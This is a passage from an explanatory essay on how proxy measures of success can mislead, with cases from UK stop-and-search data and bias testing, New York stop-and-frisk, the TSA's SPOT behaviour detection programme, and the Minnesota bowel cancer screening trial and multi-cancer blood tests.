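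Incorrect records are harder to deal with. Since April 2020 the Home Office has also collected the reason for each arrest that follows a search, because an arrest for the suspected offence suggests the search succeeded. But it warns that some forces enter the search reason as the arrest reason by default, and that others record every arrest reason as "other".

Suppose two forces each make 100 arrests after searches for weapons, 60 for weapons and 40 for drugs. In both forces, 60% of arrests matched the suspicion. But if one force's system copies the search reason, its data will show a match rate of 100%, and if the other force always enters "other", its data will show 0%. Copying the search reason is especially harmful because it treats the officer's suspicion as evidence that the suspicion was correct.

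The reason for arrest and the linked outcome are separate data, so this warning does not directly undermine the 23.9%. There is also a rough independent check for offensive weapon searches. Officers found a weapon in 12.3% of them and recorded a linked outcome in 12.1%, so the two measures closely agree.

The same check works less well for section 60. StopWatch reports that in the year to March 2024 officers made 5,145 of these searches and found weapons on 71 people, or 1.4%. Yet 3.3% of the searches had a linked outcome, or about 170 if that percentage applies to all of them. The power also covers "dangerous instruments", which officers may not have counted as weapons, and the count of weapons may be incomplete. Officers may have counted outcomes as linked too readily. Whatever the explanation, one of the two figures is a poor measure of how often section 60 searches find weapons.

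Revisions to the data can be nearly as large as the changes between years. StopWatch's summary of the original release for the year to March 2024 gives a linked rate of 23%, but the following year's bulletin gives 22.2% for the same period. Allowing for rounding, the revision was between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. The reported rise over the next year was 1.7 points.

Supervisors could catch some mistakes. Eighteen forces told the Home Office that a sergeant or other supervisor reviews every search record, and many forces also check samples of records against video from officers' body-worn cameras. Their checks cover, for example, whether the grounds for the search were sufficient and whether officers followed the right safeguards. Supervisors would need to compare those grounds with the object found, which the camera may well have recorded, to check whether the two were linked.

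### Local definitions

Forces also publish their own figures, under names that can be confusing. South Yorkshire Police's *Stop and search* (2026) covers 3,164 searches between January and March 2026. It gives "positive outcomes" as 30% and "items searched for found" as 26%. The difference of four percentage points is not necessarily the share of searches in which officers found something unrelated.

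However, the force lists 447 arrests and 353 out-of-court disposals, which suggests that a positive outcome means the police took action. If so, the 4% is the minimum share of searches that led to action without the suspected item being found. The full share would be larger if officers sometimes found the item but took no action, perhaps because the person had a lawful reason to carry it. Neither figure measures unrelated finds, because officers can take action without finding anything.

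Between October and December 2025, British Transport Police officers found an object in 1,433 of 2,978 searches (48%) but took no further action in 2,010 (67.5%). Only 968 searches led to action, so at least 465 of the searches that found an object did not. The force could describe its success rate as 48% or as 32.5%, but neither figure measures how often officers found what they suspected.

The Hertfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner (2026), the elected official who oversees the county's police, used a still broader measure. Officers made 7,735 searches in 2025/26, 15% more than the year before, and 40% led to a "police action", which could be finding a weapon or drugs, making an arrest or using an out-of-court resolution. The rate had risen by 1.1%, and the commissioner took this as proof that officers had used the extra searches effectively.

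When a force expands its searches, one might expect the extra ones to rest on weaker suspicions, so a steady success rate would be good news if it measured how often searches found what they were for. But the rate of police action could also rise if officers switched to drug searches, looked harder or gave formal warnings to people they would previously have let go. The linked rate would rule out some of these explanations, especially if the force reported it separately for each search reason.

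### Comparing hit rates to detect bias

Researchers also use search results to study whether officers treat ethnic groups equally. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales searched Black people at 4.9 times the rate for White people, per head of population. The ratio was 4.6 for drug searches, 7.2 for offensive weapons searches and 8.8 for section 60 searches. *Investigating Disproportionality in Stop and Search in London* (Dawson, DuGuay and colleagues, 2026), a study for City Hall, describes the disparity in London as largely consistent for many years and without a clear explanation.

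The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination, compares hit rates, the share of searches that find what officers were looking for. It can suggest whether officers apply a lower standard of suspicion to one group, which search rates alone cannot show. If officers find weapons on 12% of the White people they search for weapons and on 6% of the Black people, they may be searching Black people on weaker evidence. Equal hit rates would suggest that they apply the same standard to both.

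The test's result depends on what counts as a hit. Suppose officers search 1,000 people from each of two groups for weapons. Counting unrelated finds as hits hides a real gap between the groups in the first two rows of the table and creates a false one in the last two.

| Example | Group | Weapon found | Only something else found | Any-finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | A | 120 | 40 | 16% |
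| Hidden gap | B | 80 | 80 | 16% |
| False gap | A | 100 | 30 | 13% |
| False gap | B | 100 | 90 | 19% |

In the hidden-gap case, officers were right about weapons 12% of the time for group A and 8% for group B, but the rate of all finds was the same for both groups. In the false-gap case, officers were equally accurate for both groups, but counting all finds makes it look as if they searched group A on weaker evidence. This apparent gap may arise because group B carries more cannabis or because officers search its members more thoroughly.

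The Home Office figures contain a real example of a gap that depends on the measure.

| Ethnic group | Ended in arrest | Anything found | Linked find | Unrelated find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.6% | 30.1% | 24.8% | 5.3% |
| Black | 16.7% | 29.9% | 23.3% | 6.6% |
| Mixed or Other | 17.3% | 31.9% | 25.8% | 6.1% |
| White | 14.5% | 28.4% | 23.4% | 5.1% |

Searches of Black people were more likely than searches of White people to end in arrest, by 2.2 percentage points, and to turn up something, by 1.5 points. But the linked rates are almost identical, with the rate for Black people 0.1 points lower, so the whole difference in the find rate comes from things that the officers weren't looking for. Someone who applied the outcome test to the arrest rate or the find rate, rather than the linked rate, might conclude that officers needed stronger evidence before they searched a Black person.

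Combining different kinds of search can distort even the linked rate. Suppose drug searches succeed 29% of the time and weapons searches 12% of the time, whoever is searched. If 80% of the searches of one group are for drugs and 20% are for weapons, its overall rate is 25.6%. If the split for another group is 60% and 40%, its overall rate is 22.2%. The 3.4-point gap would exist even though officers were equally accurate about both groups in each kind of search.

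A rough calculation suggests that the large disparity in searches for offensive weapons hardly lowers the linked rate for Black people. The Home Office gives each group's population and its relative search rate for each reason, so we can estimate how each group's searches divide between drugs, weapons and so on. If every group had the national linked rate for each kind of search, the overall rate would be about 23.6% for Black people and 23.7% for White people. Searches for weapons, which officers seldom find, make up a larger share of the searches of Black people, but so do searches for stolen property, which officers find fairly often. Searches for going equipped and criminal damage, which have low linked rates, make up a larger share of the searches of White people.

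The same calculation predicts an unrelated find in about 5.5% of searches for both groups, but the actual figures are 6.6% and 5.1%. Differences in the stated reasons for searching therefore don't explain why officers find unrelated items on Black people more often. Officers might search Black people more thoroughly, or carry out a larger share of these searches in places where people of any group are likely to be carrying something illegal. They might also more often give a reason for the search that differs from their real suspicion. The national totals don't show which of these explanations apply.

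An equal linked rate does not prove equal treatment either. The outcome test compares the average success of searches, not how much suspicion officers require before searching someone, and better records cannot fix this. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying a weapon. In one group, half of the people they search have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the hit rate is 30%. In another group, half have a 10% chance and half have a 20% chance, so the hit rate is 15%. The outcome test would suggest bias against the second group, even though the officers apply the same standard to everyone. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. With different numbers, it can also hide a real bias.

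### New York's search for guns

When New York police were stopping hundreds of thousands of people a year, officers filled in a form for each stop that recorded the suspected crime separately from anything they found. Researchers could therefore study how often officers who suspected a weapon found one, without counting marijuana as a success.

According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, police made 532,911 stops in 2012 and recovered 729 guns, or one gun for every 731 stops. Around 6% of stops in that period ended in an arrest, and marijuana possession was the most common charge in 2012. Using the arrest rate to measure success in finding guns would therefore overstate it about fortyfold. But one in 731 may understate the target precision of searches for guns, and make officers look worse at recognising armed people than they were, because officers made many of the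 stops on suspicion of burglary, drug offences or other crimes.

City officials also argued that the stops discouraged people from carrying guns, in which case finding few guns could even be a sign of success. That claim about the programme's effects would need evidence about shootings or gun carrying, and even if it were true, officers' suspicions about the individuals they stopped would be no more accurate.

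A 2013 report by the New York State Attorney General tracked what happened after the arrests. Of about 2.4 million stops between 2009 and 2012, roughly 150,000 led to an arrest, but only about 0.1% of the stops led to a conviction for a violent crime. Convictions are a stricter measure than finds, but they still don't measure how often officers were right about the offence they suspected, since a prosecutor can drop a case even when the officer found exactly what he was looking for.

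Goel, Rao and Shroff dealt with this more directly in *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016). From three million stops over five years, they kept only those in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. They counted a stop as a success only if the officer found a weapon, which was usually a knife. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to have a weapon, based on the form's record of the circumstances before the search.

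In more than 40% of these stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1%. An average hit rate would not show this, because a few well-founded stops can raise the average for many very weak ones. The researchers calculated that police could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances of finding one.

The estimates also allowed a better comparison between groups. Black and Hispanic people made up a disproportionate share of the stops with little chance of success, which Goel, Rao and Shroff traced to two causes. Officers required less evidence to stop people of any race in high-crime, mostly minority areas, particularly in public housing. They also required less evidence to stop Black and Hispanic people than to stop white people in similar circumstances.

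These conclusions depend on what officers wrote down. An officer may have noticed a bulge in a coat or a nervous movement but described it only vaguely on the form, so the stop could have been more likely to turn up a weapon than the model estimated. Officers also filled in the forms after the stop and may have overstated their reasons, which would make a weak suspicion look stronger. But the study counted a stop as successful only if officers found a weapon, whereas a comparison of arrest rates can also count stops where they found only marijuana.

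## Does beating random selection show that an alarm works?

Officers find guns and drugs often enough for analysts to measure how often the officers' suspicions were right. Airport security staff also look for terrorists, who are so rare that even an excellent method for spotting them would almost never find one. US officials tested one such method by comparing it with random selection, using arrests and illegal items as stand-ins for terrorism.

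In SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers watched passengers for behaviour that might betray bad intentions. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing it in October 2003. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), the second of two audits of SPOT by Congress's audit office, reported that by 2012 about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports and TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. TSA wrote in its strategic plan that behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm", along with people connected to terrorist networks.

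### From a nervous passenger to an arrest

Officers worked in pairs near the checkpoint queue. They had about 30 seconds to look at each passenger, and they sometimes started a short conversation. Their list contained 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. Each sign was worth points, and the officers added these up in their heads.

If a passenger's points passed a threshold, the officers sent the passenger to secondary screening, which took about 13 minutes. Staff searched the passenger and any bags while the officers checked travel documents, chatted with the passenger and watched for more signs. The officers called the police if the points passed a higher threshold or if they found something such as a false passport. The police could ignore the call, release the passenger, ask questions, check for outstanding warrants or make an arrest.

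The alarm here is the referral to secondary screening, and the target is an intention to cause harm.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) covers May 2004 to August 2008, when about 2 billion passengers boarded aircraft at SPOT airports. Officers referred 151,943 people to secondary screening and 14,104 of those to the police, who arrested 1,083. About 0.7% of the alarms ended in an arrest.

| Recorded reason for arrest | Arrests | Share |
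|---|---|---|
| Being in the country illegally | 427 | 39% |
| Outstanding warrant | 209 | 19% |
| Fraudulent documents | 166 | 15% |
| Other | 128 | 12% |
| Suspected drugs | 125 | 12% |
| No reason given | 16 | 1% |
| Undeclared currency | 8 | 1% |
| Suspect documents | 4 | Under 1% |

GAO used the police notes to find a more specific reason for 43 of the 144 arrests under "other" or "no reason given". The remaining 101 included arrests for drunkenness, unruly behaviour, theft and domestic violence.

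TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases. They also told GAO that nobody knew whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. In 2013 officials said air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for such links, but TSA could not document the number and rarely learned what the agencies found. As examples, it gave GAO three reports about passengers carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash.

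TSA nevertheless cited some of the arrests as signs of success. In one example, officers referred a passenger, and police in Portland, Oregon, then arrested that person for failing to appear in court on a theft charge. A former training manager told GAO that TSA knew the training worked partly because officers had identified drug couriers and people with outstanding warrants. These are incidental findings if the target is terrorism.

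However, the lack of terrorists among the arrests is weak evidence against SPOT. Suppose that one passenger in 100 million is planning an attack, and that officers are ten times as likely to refer that person as anyone else. We would then expect 0.015 attackers among 152,000 referrals. Even a method that good would probably have found no terrorists in four years.

### The comparison with random passengers

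TSA's parent department hired the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation, to test SPOT. The results appeared in April 2011 in the Department of Homeland Security's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study* (2011). The researchers wanted to know whether SPOT identified "high-risk" travellers, meaning people who were knowingly trying to defeat airport security. They counted four outcomes:

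- an arrest
- possession of a serious prohibited or illegal item
- possession of fraudulent documents, which was a subset of the illegal items
- a combined outcome, meaning an arrest, an illegal item or both

A passenger could meet any of these definitions without intending to harm anyone.

For 11 months from December 2009, officers at 43 airports screened randomly selected passengers alongside their usual work. At set times, they were supposed to send the first person who passed a marker at the queue entrance to secondary screening, regardless of behaviour. The researchers compared 71,589 randomly selected passengers with 23,265 whom officers had referred under SPOT at the same airports.

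SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome. *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis* (Willis, 2011), given to Congress on the department's behalf, cited a single figure of nine times. TSA later told Congress in a letter that the study showed "a scientifically valid basis" for the programme. GAO disagreed, saying the department had not designed the study to fully validate whether behaviour detection could reliably identify people who posed a security risk.

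An alarm can also beat random selection by a large ratio and still rarely succeed. According to Willis, about 1 in 750 travellers met the definition of the combined outcome, an arrest or the discovery of a serious illegal item. If the ratio of nine refers to that outcome, as his definition of high risk implies, about 1.2% of SPOT referrals met it.

The ratio also doesn't show how many high-risk travellers the officers missed. Between 2004 and 2008, officers referred about 1 in 13,000 of the passengers who boarded at SPOT airports. If high-risk travellers were nine times as likely as others to be referred, officers referred only about 1 in 1,500 of them. The rate was this low partly because officers did not cover every checkpoint, but a programme can do much better than random selection and still miss almost everyone it is meant to find.

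### What the auditors found

GAO obtained the study's data and found that its most serious fault concerned the arrests. Passengers referred under SPOT arrived at secondary screening with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while randomly selected passengers usually arrived with few or none. The threshold for calling the police was the same for both groups, so officers were more likely to call the police about the SPOT passengers, which made those passengers more likely to be arrested.

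The reasons for arrest also differed. Every randomly selected passenger whom police arrested had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for something else, such as an outstanding warrant, public intoxication or disorderly conduct.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of passengers in both groups have an outstanding warrant, and that police check 14% of the SPOT passengers but only 0.5% of those selected at random. Police will then arrest 0.14% of the first group and 0.005% of the second. SPOT will look 28 times as good as random selection at finding wanted people, even though the behaviour officers look for has nothing to do with warrants.

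The ratio of 52 probably comes from arrests. Willis put the arrest rate among ordinary travellers at 1 in 10,000. At 49 airports in 2011 and 2012, about 0.6% of SPOT referrals led to an arrest, which is 60 times that rate. At the lower rate, there would have been only about seven arrests among the random passengers in the study. If there had been 14, the ratio would have been 26.

The combined outcome has the same problem. Every random passenger who was arrested also had an illegal item, so counting arrests didn't change the random group's rate. But it raised the rate for SPOT, where police arrested people for many other reasons. GAO said that without the arrests, the study found SPOT only "slightly more likely" than random selection to identify people with illegal items or false documents. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum ratio of four, and the public version of GAO's report omits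 the detailed results because TSA considered them sensitive.

GAO found several other faults:

- **Officers knew which passengers were random.** They may have searched them less thoroughly because they expected to find less. The contractor had trained officers to treat both groups alike but could not fully control what they did.
- **The airports were not a random sample.** The contractor had proposed sampling from 143 airports, but TSA used 43 whose local officials decided to take part.
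- **The timing was uneven.** About 61% of the random screenings took place between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT referrals. Differences between summer travellers and others could therefore look like differences between the two methods.
- **Some of the random selection wasn't random.** At one airport, officers called out a number such as "seven" and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 airports to check on the work, nine of them in the last two months.

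At least one of these faults would have made SPOT look less effective. Some airports left potentially lower-risk passengers out of the random group, which would have raised that group's rate of finds.

The researchers had also tested 41 signs against 247,630 earlier referrals and reported that 14 predicted a high-risk outcome. When GAO repeated the analysis with all the records together, 18 signs predicted a higher chance of at least one outcome, but 20 predicted a lower chance of at least one. GAO warned that the database was too unreliable to support firm conclusions.

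The 20 negative results may also be unreliable because the database contained only people whom officers had already referred. A passenger with few points for one sign needed more points from other signs to be referred, so a sign that is mildly useful in the whole queue could look useless or even misleading within this group.

The department rejected most of the criticism. It said the study's limitations did not bias the results enough to change the conclusion, and that GAO's statistical methods produced misleading results about the signs. It added that an independent advisory committee agreed SPOT was substantially better than random screening. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis with the same techniques. It also said the committee had seen neither the data nor the final report. Several committee members had complained that these restrictions hampered their work.

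The two sides also disagreed about earlier research. GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people trying to detect lies from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, little better than chance. The department answered that most of this research involved trivial lies told in laboratories, and that its own supporting studies were unpublished for security reasons. GAO pointed out that some of the published studies involved high stakes, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. In *Answers to Questions from House Hearing on Behavioral Science and Security*, the department had described the published research as mixed.

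The department was right that results from one setting may not apply in another. But that is also true of its own study, since a traveller with a false passport is in a different situation from someone about to attack an aircraft.

It also argued that SPOT only tried to identify people who showed emotions such as fear or stress and might therefore be high-risk, not liars or terrorists specifically. This goal is much easier to meet than the one in TSA's strategic plan. If the goal is only to detect fear, an officer who refers a passenger with a fear of flying has raised a correct alarm.

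### What the comparison measures

Comparing alarms with random searches accounts for the background rate of finds, as long as investigators search both groups equally thoroughly. Random searches can also serve as a routine safeguard.

Even a fair comparison tests the officers' choices as a whole, not their stated reasons. GAO described a small study, published in 2010, of a similar programme in another country. Security officials followed up more often on passengers selected for their behaviour than on passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the original result owed more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

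The comparison is also limited to the outcome that researchers count. Suppose a certain behaviour appears in 10% of ordinary passengers and 40% of those with false passports. Officers who select people for that behaviour will find false passports about four times as often as random searches do. What this means for terrorism depends on how often terrorists show the same behaviour:

| Share of terrorists who show the behaviour | Chance of selecting a terrorist, compared with random selection |
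|---|---|
| 80% | 8 times as high |
| 10% | The same |
| 2% | One-fifth as high |

In the last row, replacing random searches with behaviour detection would make an attack easier, perhaps because terrorists have trained themselves to stay calm. But the result for false passports would be the same in every row.

### Can false papers stand in for terrorism?

The best argument for using these outcomes is that attackers, the real target, are too rare to study directly. The 71,589 random passengers almost certainly included no one about to attack an aircraft, and a study a hundred times larger might not have included one either. If smugglers and attackers both fear discovery, officers who can recognise that fear in a smuggler may recognise it in an attacker. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the validation study assumed it without testing it.

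GAO cited two reviews from 2008 that cast doubt on it. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, criticised studies that treated catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists. The National Research Council found that scientific support for linking behaviour to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent. The department cited the same review in SPOT's defence, because SPOT looks for simple emotions. But officers' ability to recognise fear doesn't show that fear distinguishes terrorists from other passengers.

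Some proxies are closer to the target than others. A passenger who has hidden a weapon is trying to get something dangerous past security. A drunk passenger may not be hiding anything, and an immigrant without legal status may fear officials for reasons that don't apply to an attacker with a valid passport. TSA's performance plan from 2012 rated the number of arrests 1 for validity as a measure of officers' performance, and rated artfully concealed prohibited items 3.

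Proxies are also easy to pursue directly. TSA fired a manager at Newark airport after an investigation found that the manager had told officers to look for passengers whose passports lacked valid visas or entry stamps and refer them. Officers who followed this instruction could have beaten random selection at finding immigration offences without observing anyone's behaviour.

Guidance from the White House budget office, which GAO cited, requires a proxy to correlate with better security. An agency should also be able to show how the two are connected, for example with a model. TSA's performance plan listed the relationship between its high-risk outcomes and actual terrorists as something to assess, but scored the existing data on it zero for validity, reliability and frequency. The plan also said that TSA did not expect to measure the relationship precisely.

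Checkpoint video may have offered some direct evidence. GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports on at least 23 occasions. One was on his way to join terrorists in Somalia, and another was going to Pakistan for training. GAO recommended that TSA study whether it could use the video to see how such people behaved, and the department agreed that this might be useful. Reviewers could watch the recordings without knowing which travellers were the suspects, and count how often the suspects showed the signs compared with others in the same queue. This would at least test the signs on people with terrorist aims, although the sample would be tiny and someone travelling to a training camp may behave differently from someone carrying a bomb.

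TSA also planned to send actors through checkpoints with tasks meant to cause stress. Actors don't risk death or prison, so this test could not settle the question alone. A stronger case for the proxy would combine such tests with the video evidence and a blind comparison, in which searchers did not know why each passenger had been selected. If the same signs predicted hidden weapons as well as false passports, and also appeared in the recordings of known plotters, there would be more reason to expect an attacker to show them.

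### What became of SPOT

In 2013 GAO recommended that the department limit funding for behaviour detection until TSA had scientific evidence that the method could identify threats. The department refused, arguing that cutting one layer of security could weaken the others, and promised a shorter list of signs and new tests in 2014. GAO then asked Congress to consider the lack of evidence when deciding on future funding.

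TSA later cut the list to 36 signs. In 2017 GAO reported that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then TSA had abolished the separate job of behaviour detection officer and moved the remaining officers into its ordinary screening workforce.

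## How much of a screening test's benefit can be luck?

Bowel cancer is common enough for researchers to screen thousands of people and count how many later die of it, which TSA could not do for the threat it screened for. But fewer deaths don't prove that the alarms were right. If a test sends enough people for a thorough examination, doctors will find some cancers that had nothing to do with the test result. In the 1990s, two groups of researchers tried to calculate how much of a well-known trial's success came from such chance detections.

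A form that records both what was suspected and what was found can reveal an incidental finding but not a chance detection, because in a chance detection the two match.

### The Minnesota trial

The Minnesota Colon Cancer Control Study tested stool samples for traces of blood too small to see, because bowel cancers often bleed. Researchers randomly assigned 46,551 people aged 50 to 80 without symptoms to have the test every year, every two years or not at all. People who tested positive were offered a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the whole large bowel with a camera.

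The federal Agency for Health Care Policy and Research's *Colorectal Cancer Screening* (1998) gives the results after 13 years. Bowel cancer had killed 5.88 of every 1,000 people in the group tested annually and 8.83 of every 1,000 in the unscreened group, so the death rate was 33% lower with annual testing. If the three groups were about the same size, annual testing prevented roughly 46 deaths.

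Haemorrhoids and ulcers also bleed, and aspirin can make the stomach bleed by irritating it. Turnips and horseradish can turn the test positive without any blood, because they contain substances that react with the chemical used to detect it. So a person with a tumour that isn't bleeding can test positive because of haemorrhoids, have a colonoscopy and learn about the tumour.

The Minnesota laboratory made such coincidences more likely by rehydrating most of the slides, adding a few drops of water to the dried samples before testing them. According to *Colorectal Cancer* (1996), guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force, this raised the test's recall (sensitivity) from 81% to 92%, but it also raised the share of people without cancer who tested positive from 2% to 10%. Target precision fell from 6% to 2%, so about 49 of every 50 positive tests were false alarms about cancer.

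As these alarms added up over 13 years, 38% of people in the annual group had at least one colonoscopy, according to an evidence review by Pignone, Rich and colleagues (2002), although the task force's guidance also cites 32%. Ahlquist, Moertel and colleagues soon questioned whether the trial's benefit came from the selective detection of cancer or was an artefact, in letters to the journal that had published it (*Screening for Colorectal Cancer*).

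### Lang and Ransohoff's model

Lang and Ransohoff (1994), in *Fecal occult blood screening for colorectal cancer*, tried to estimate how many deaths the trial would have prevented if the test had picked people by chance. In outline, the calculation works like this:

1. Each year, a certain share of the group takes the test.
2. About 10% of those tests come back positive for reasons unrelated to cancer.
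3. A certain share of the people who test positive have a colonoscopy.
4. Colonoscopy makes these people less likely to die of bowel cancer, because doctors remove growths and find cancers early.
5. The deaths prevented in this way, added up over the follow-up period, are divided by the reduction that the trial observed.

The model therefore needs five numbers: the length of follow-up, the share of people who take the test, the share who agree to a colonoscopy, the rate of positive tests, and the percentage by which colonoscopy reduces deaths. It includes no information about which cancers bleed, so in effect it treats the test as if it picked people for colonoscopy at random.

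Using published data, including the trial's own, Lang and Ransohoff concluded that one third to one half of the reduction in deaths may have come from chance selection. That would be 15 to 23 of the 46 deaths. They called annual testing with rehydrated slides "a haphazard method for selecting persons for colonoscopy".

### The trial researchers' reply

The trial's researchers disputed these assumptions in a letter the same year. Three years later, Ederer, Church and Mandel (1997) reran the model in *Fecal Occult Blood Screening in the Minnesota Study*. They took four of the five numbers directly from the trial. For the fifth, they assumed that colonoscopy reduces deaths from bowel cancer by 60%, a figure based on another study.

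The trial's researchers also corrected for cancers that both the stool test and random selection would have found. Random selection sometimes picks a person whose cancer is bleeding, whom the stool test would probably have picked anyway. Lang and Ransohoff's model counts the benefit of finding these cancers as luck, whereas the trial's researchers credited it to the test.

With this correction, Ederer and colleagues attributed 16% to 25% of the reduction in deaths, or about 7 to 11 of the 46 deaths, to chance and the rest to the test's ability to detect bleeding cancers.

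### Which assumption drives the disagreement?

A much simpler calculation than either group's comes close to both results. Suppose the colonoscopies were spread evenly over the 13 years. Since 38% of people had had one by the end, an average of 19% had already had one over the period. If colonoscopy prevents 60% of bowel cancer deaths, colonoscopies assigned by lottery would have prevented 0.19 × 0.60, or 11.4%, of all such deaths. The reduction in the trial was 33.4%, so luck could account for 11.4 / 33.4, or 34%, of the benefit. This is near the bottom of Lang and Ransohoff's range.

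If bleeding would have led doctors to half of those cancers anyway, luck was necessary only for the other half, which accounts for 5.7% of deaths and 17% of the benefit. This is near the bottom of the range in the reply. Half is plausible because screening found 49% of the cancers in the annual group, though some of those were chance detections.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deaths prevented by luck | Share of the benefit |
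|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 11.4% | 34% |
| Bleeding would have revealed 30% of the cancers anyway | 8.0% | 24% |
| Bleeding would have revealed 50% of the cancers anyway | 5.7% | 17% |
| Colonoscopy prevents 80% of deaths instead of 60% | 15.2% | 46% |
| 32% of people had a colonoscopy instead of 38% | 9.6% | 29% |
| All the colonoscopies took place at the start | 22.8% | 68% |

The correction for overlap is enough to explain the disagreement. Halving Lang and Ransohoff's range of one third to one half gives 17% to 25%, almost exactly the range in the reply. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two groups may also have used different values for the other numbers.

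The correction also changes what the model estimates. Without it, the model estimates how much of the benefit would remain if a lottery replaced the test, and with it, how much would be lost if the test still caught every bleeding cancer but never raised a false alarm. Cancers that would have been found either way count only towards the first figure. In the simple calculation, a lottery would have achieved 34% of the benefit, and a test without false alarms would have lost only 17%.

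The share of detected cancers that a test finds by luck depends on its recall, which is itself uncertain. Suppose unrelated causes turn 10% of tests positive, whether or not the person has cancer, and one round of testing finds 50 of 100 cancers. The 50 missed cancers are then 90% of those the test could not detect from their bleeding. There were therefore about 55.6 such cancers, and the test found about 5.6 of them by luck, which is 11% of the 50 it found. The same calculation gives 1% if recall is 92%, and 26% if recall is 30%.

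Published estimates of recall cover most of that range. Pignone and colleagues cite a later study that found 50% recall for rehydrated slides, compared with 92% in Minnesota. Some tumours may never bleed, in which case yearly testing would find them only by luck.

Both groups' ranges are less precise than they look, because the total benefit is also uncertain. After 18 years the reduction in deaths was still 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 49%. If luck prevented 11.4% of deaths, it would account for 67% of a 17% reduction and 23% of a 49% reduction.

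### Evidence from other groups and trials

Trials in Britain and Denmark give better evidence that the test works. They tested people every two years, used slides without added water, and referred only about 4% of those screened to colonoscopy. Deaths from bowel cancer still fell by 15% in the British trial and 18% in the Danish one. Choosing that many people at random for colonoscopy would have prevented only about 2.5% of these deaths, even if every colonoscopy had taken place at the start and had cut the person's risk of dying from bowel cancer by 60%. Luck could therefore explain at most about a sixth of the benefit.

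By year 13, 28% of the Minnesota group that took the test every two years had had a colonoscopy, so the simple calculation predicts that luck alone would prevent 8.4% of deaths. The actual reduction was about 6% and was not statistically significant. Chance variation could explain the shortfall, especially as the reduction had grown to 21% by year 18, but colonoscopy may also have prevented fewer than 60% of deaths during the first 13 years. If so, both groups of researchers may have overestimated the effect of luck.

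The difference in deaths between the two screened groups is also hard to explain by the number of colonoscopies alone. The annual group had 10 percentage points more people with a colonoscopy, which should have prevented only another 3% of deaths by chance. The observed difference was about 27 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise because there were so few deaths.

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research also pointed out that, in the Minnesota data, the more positive slides a person had, the more likely doctors were to find cancer. If haemorrhoids and turnips had caused all the positive results, the number of positive slides should have made no difference.

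### Growths that rarely bleed

Luck probably matters more for adenomas, benign growths that sometimes turn into cancer over many years. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results*, a modelling study of stool tests, explains that adenomas seldom bleed, so doctors find them mainly when a test happens to be positive for another reason. These are incidental findings if the test is meant to find only cancer, but chance detections if it is meant to find adenomas too.

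Figures in the USPSTF guidance support this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 20% to 30% of people with positive tests, and autopsy studies found polyps, a broader category that includes adenomas, in 10% to 33% of older adults. The groups are not strictly comparable, but a positive test seems to be weak evidence that someone has an adenoma. For cancer, the Minnesota figures imply a base rate of about 0.2%, so even a precision of 2% is about nine times what random selection would achieve.

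Removing adenomas can prevent cancer, but the effect takes years to appear. After 13 years, the three Minnesota groups had similar numbers of new bowel cancers. After 18 years, the group screened annually had 20% fewer than the unscreened group, and the group screened every two years had 17% fewer. According to a commentary in NEJM Journal Watch, the fall was attributed to more colonoscopies and polyp removals. The 1997 reply covered only the first 13 years, so its estimate of 16% to 25% may be too low for the trial's long-term benefit.

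### Blood tests for many cancers

Newer tests look for many cancers at once. The best-studied, Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, looks for chemical patterns that cancers leave on fragments of DNA in the blood. A positive result from one of these tests predicts both that the person has cancer and where in the body it began. Doctors use the second prediction to decide where to look first.

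Suppose the test points to the lung, a lung scan shows nothing, and doctors then find cancer in the bowel. The main trials count this result as a true positive, because the person has cancer, and record the wrong location in a separate accuracy figure.

*Safety and Performance Results from Pathfinder 2* (Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reported on 32,007 Americans aged 50 or over. Of the 287 who tested positive, 173 were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, a precision of 60.3%. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* gives the results of a larger British trial over three annual rounds of testing. The last row of the table applies each trial's location accuracy to all the cancers found after a positive test.

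| | PATHFINDER 2 | NHS-Galleri |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 287 | 1,801 |
| Cancer found anywhere | 173 | 937 |
| Reported precision | 60.3% | 52.0% |
| Accuracy of predicted location | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Precision if the location must also be right | 55% | 48% |

Requiring the right location lowers precision by four or five percentage points. The drop may be larger if only the first predicted location counts. According to Outcomes4Me, a health company, PATHFINDER 2 counted a location as correct if either of the top two predicted sites was right. In the earlier PATHFINDER study, the first prediction was right 85% of the time, and one of the first two was right 97% of the time. If the first prediction was also right 85% of the time in PATHFINDER 2, precision would be 51% when only that prediction counts.

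When a blood test indicates lung cancer but doctors find bowel cancer instead, the test may have picked up a real signal from the bowel cancer that the software mistook for lung cancer. In that case, the detection was not due to chance.

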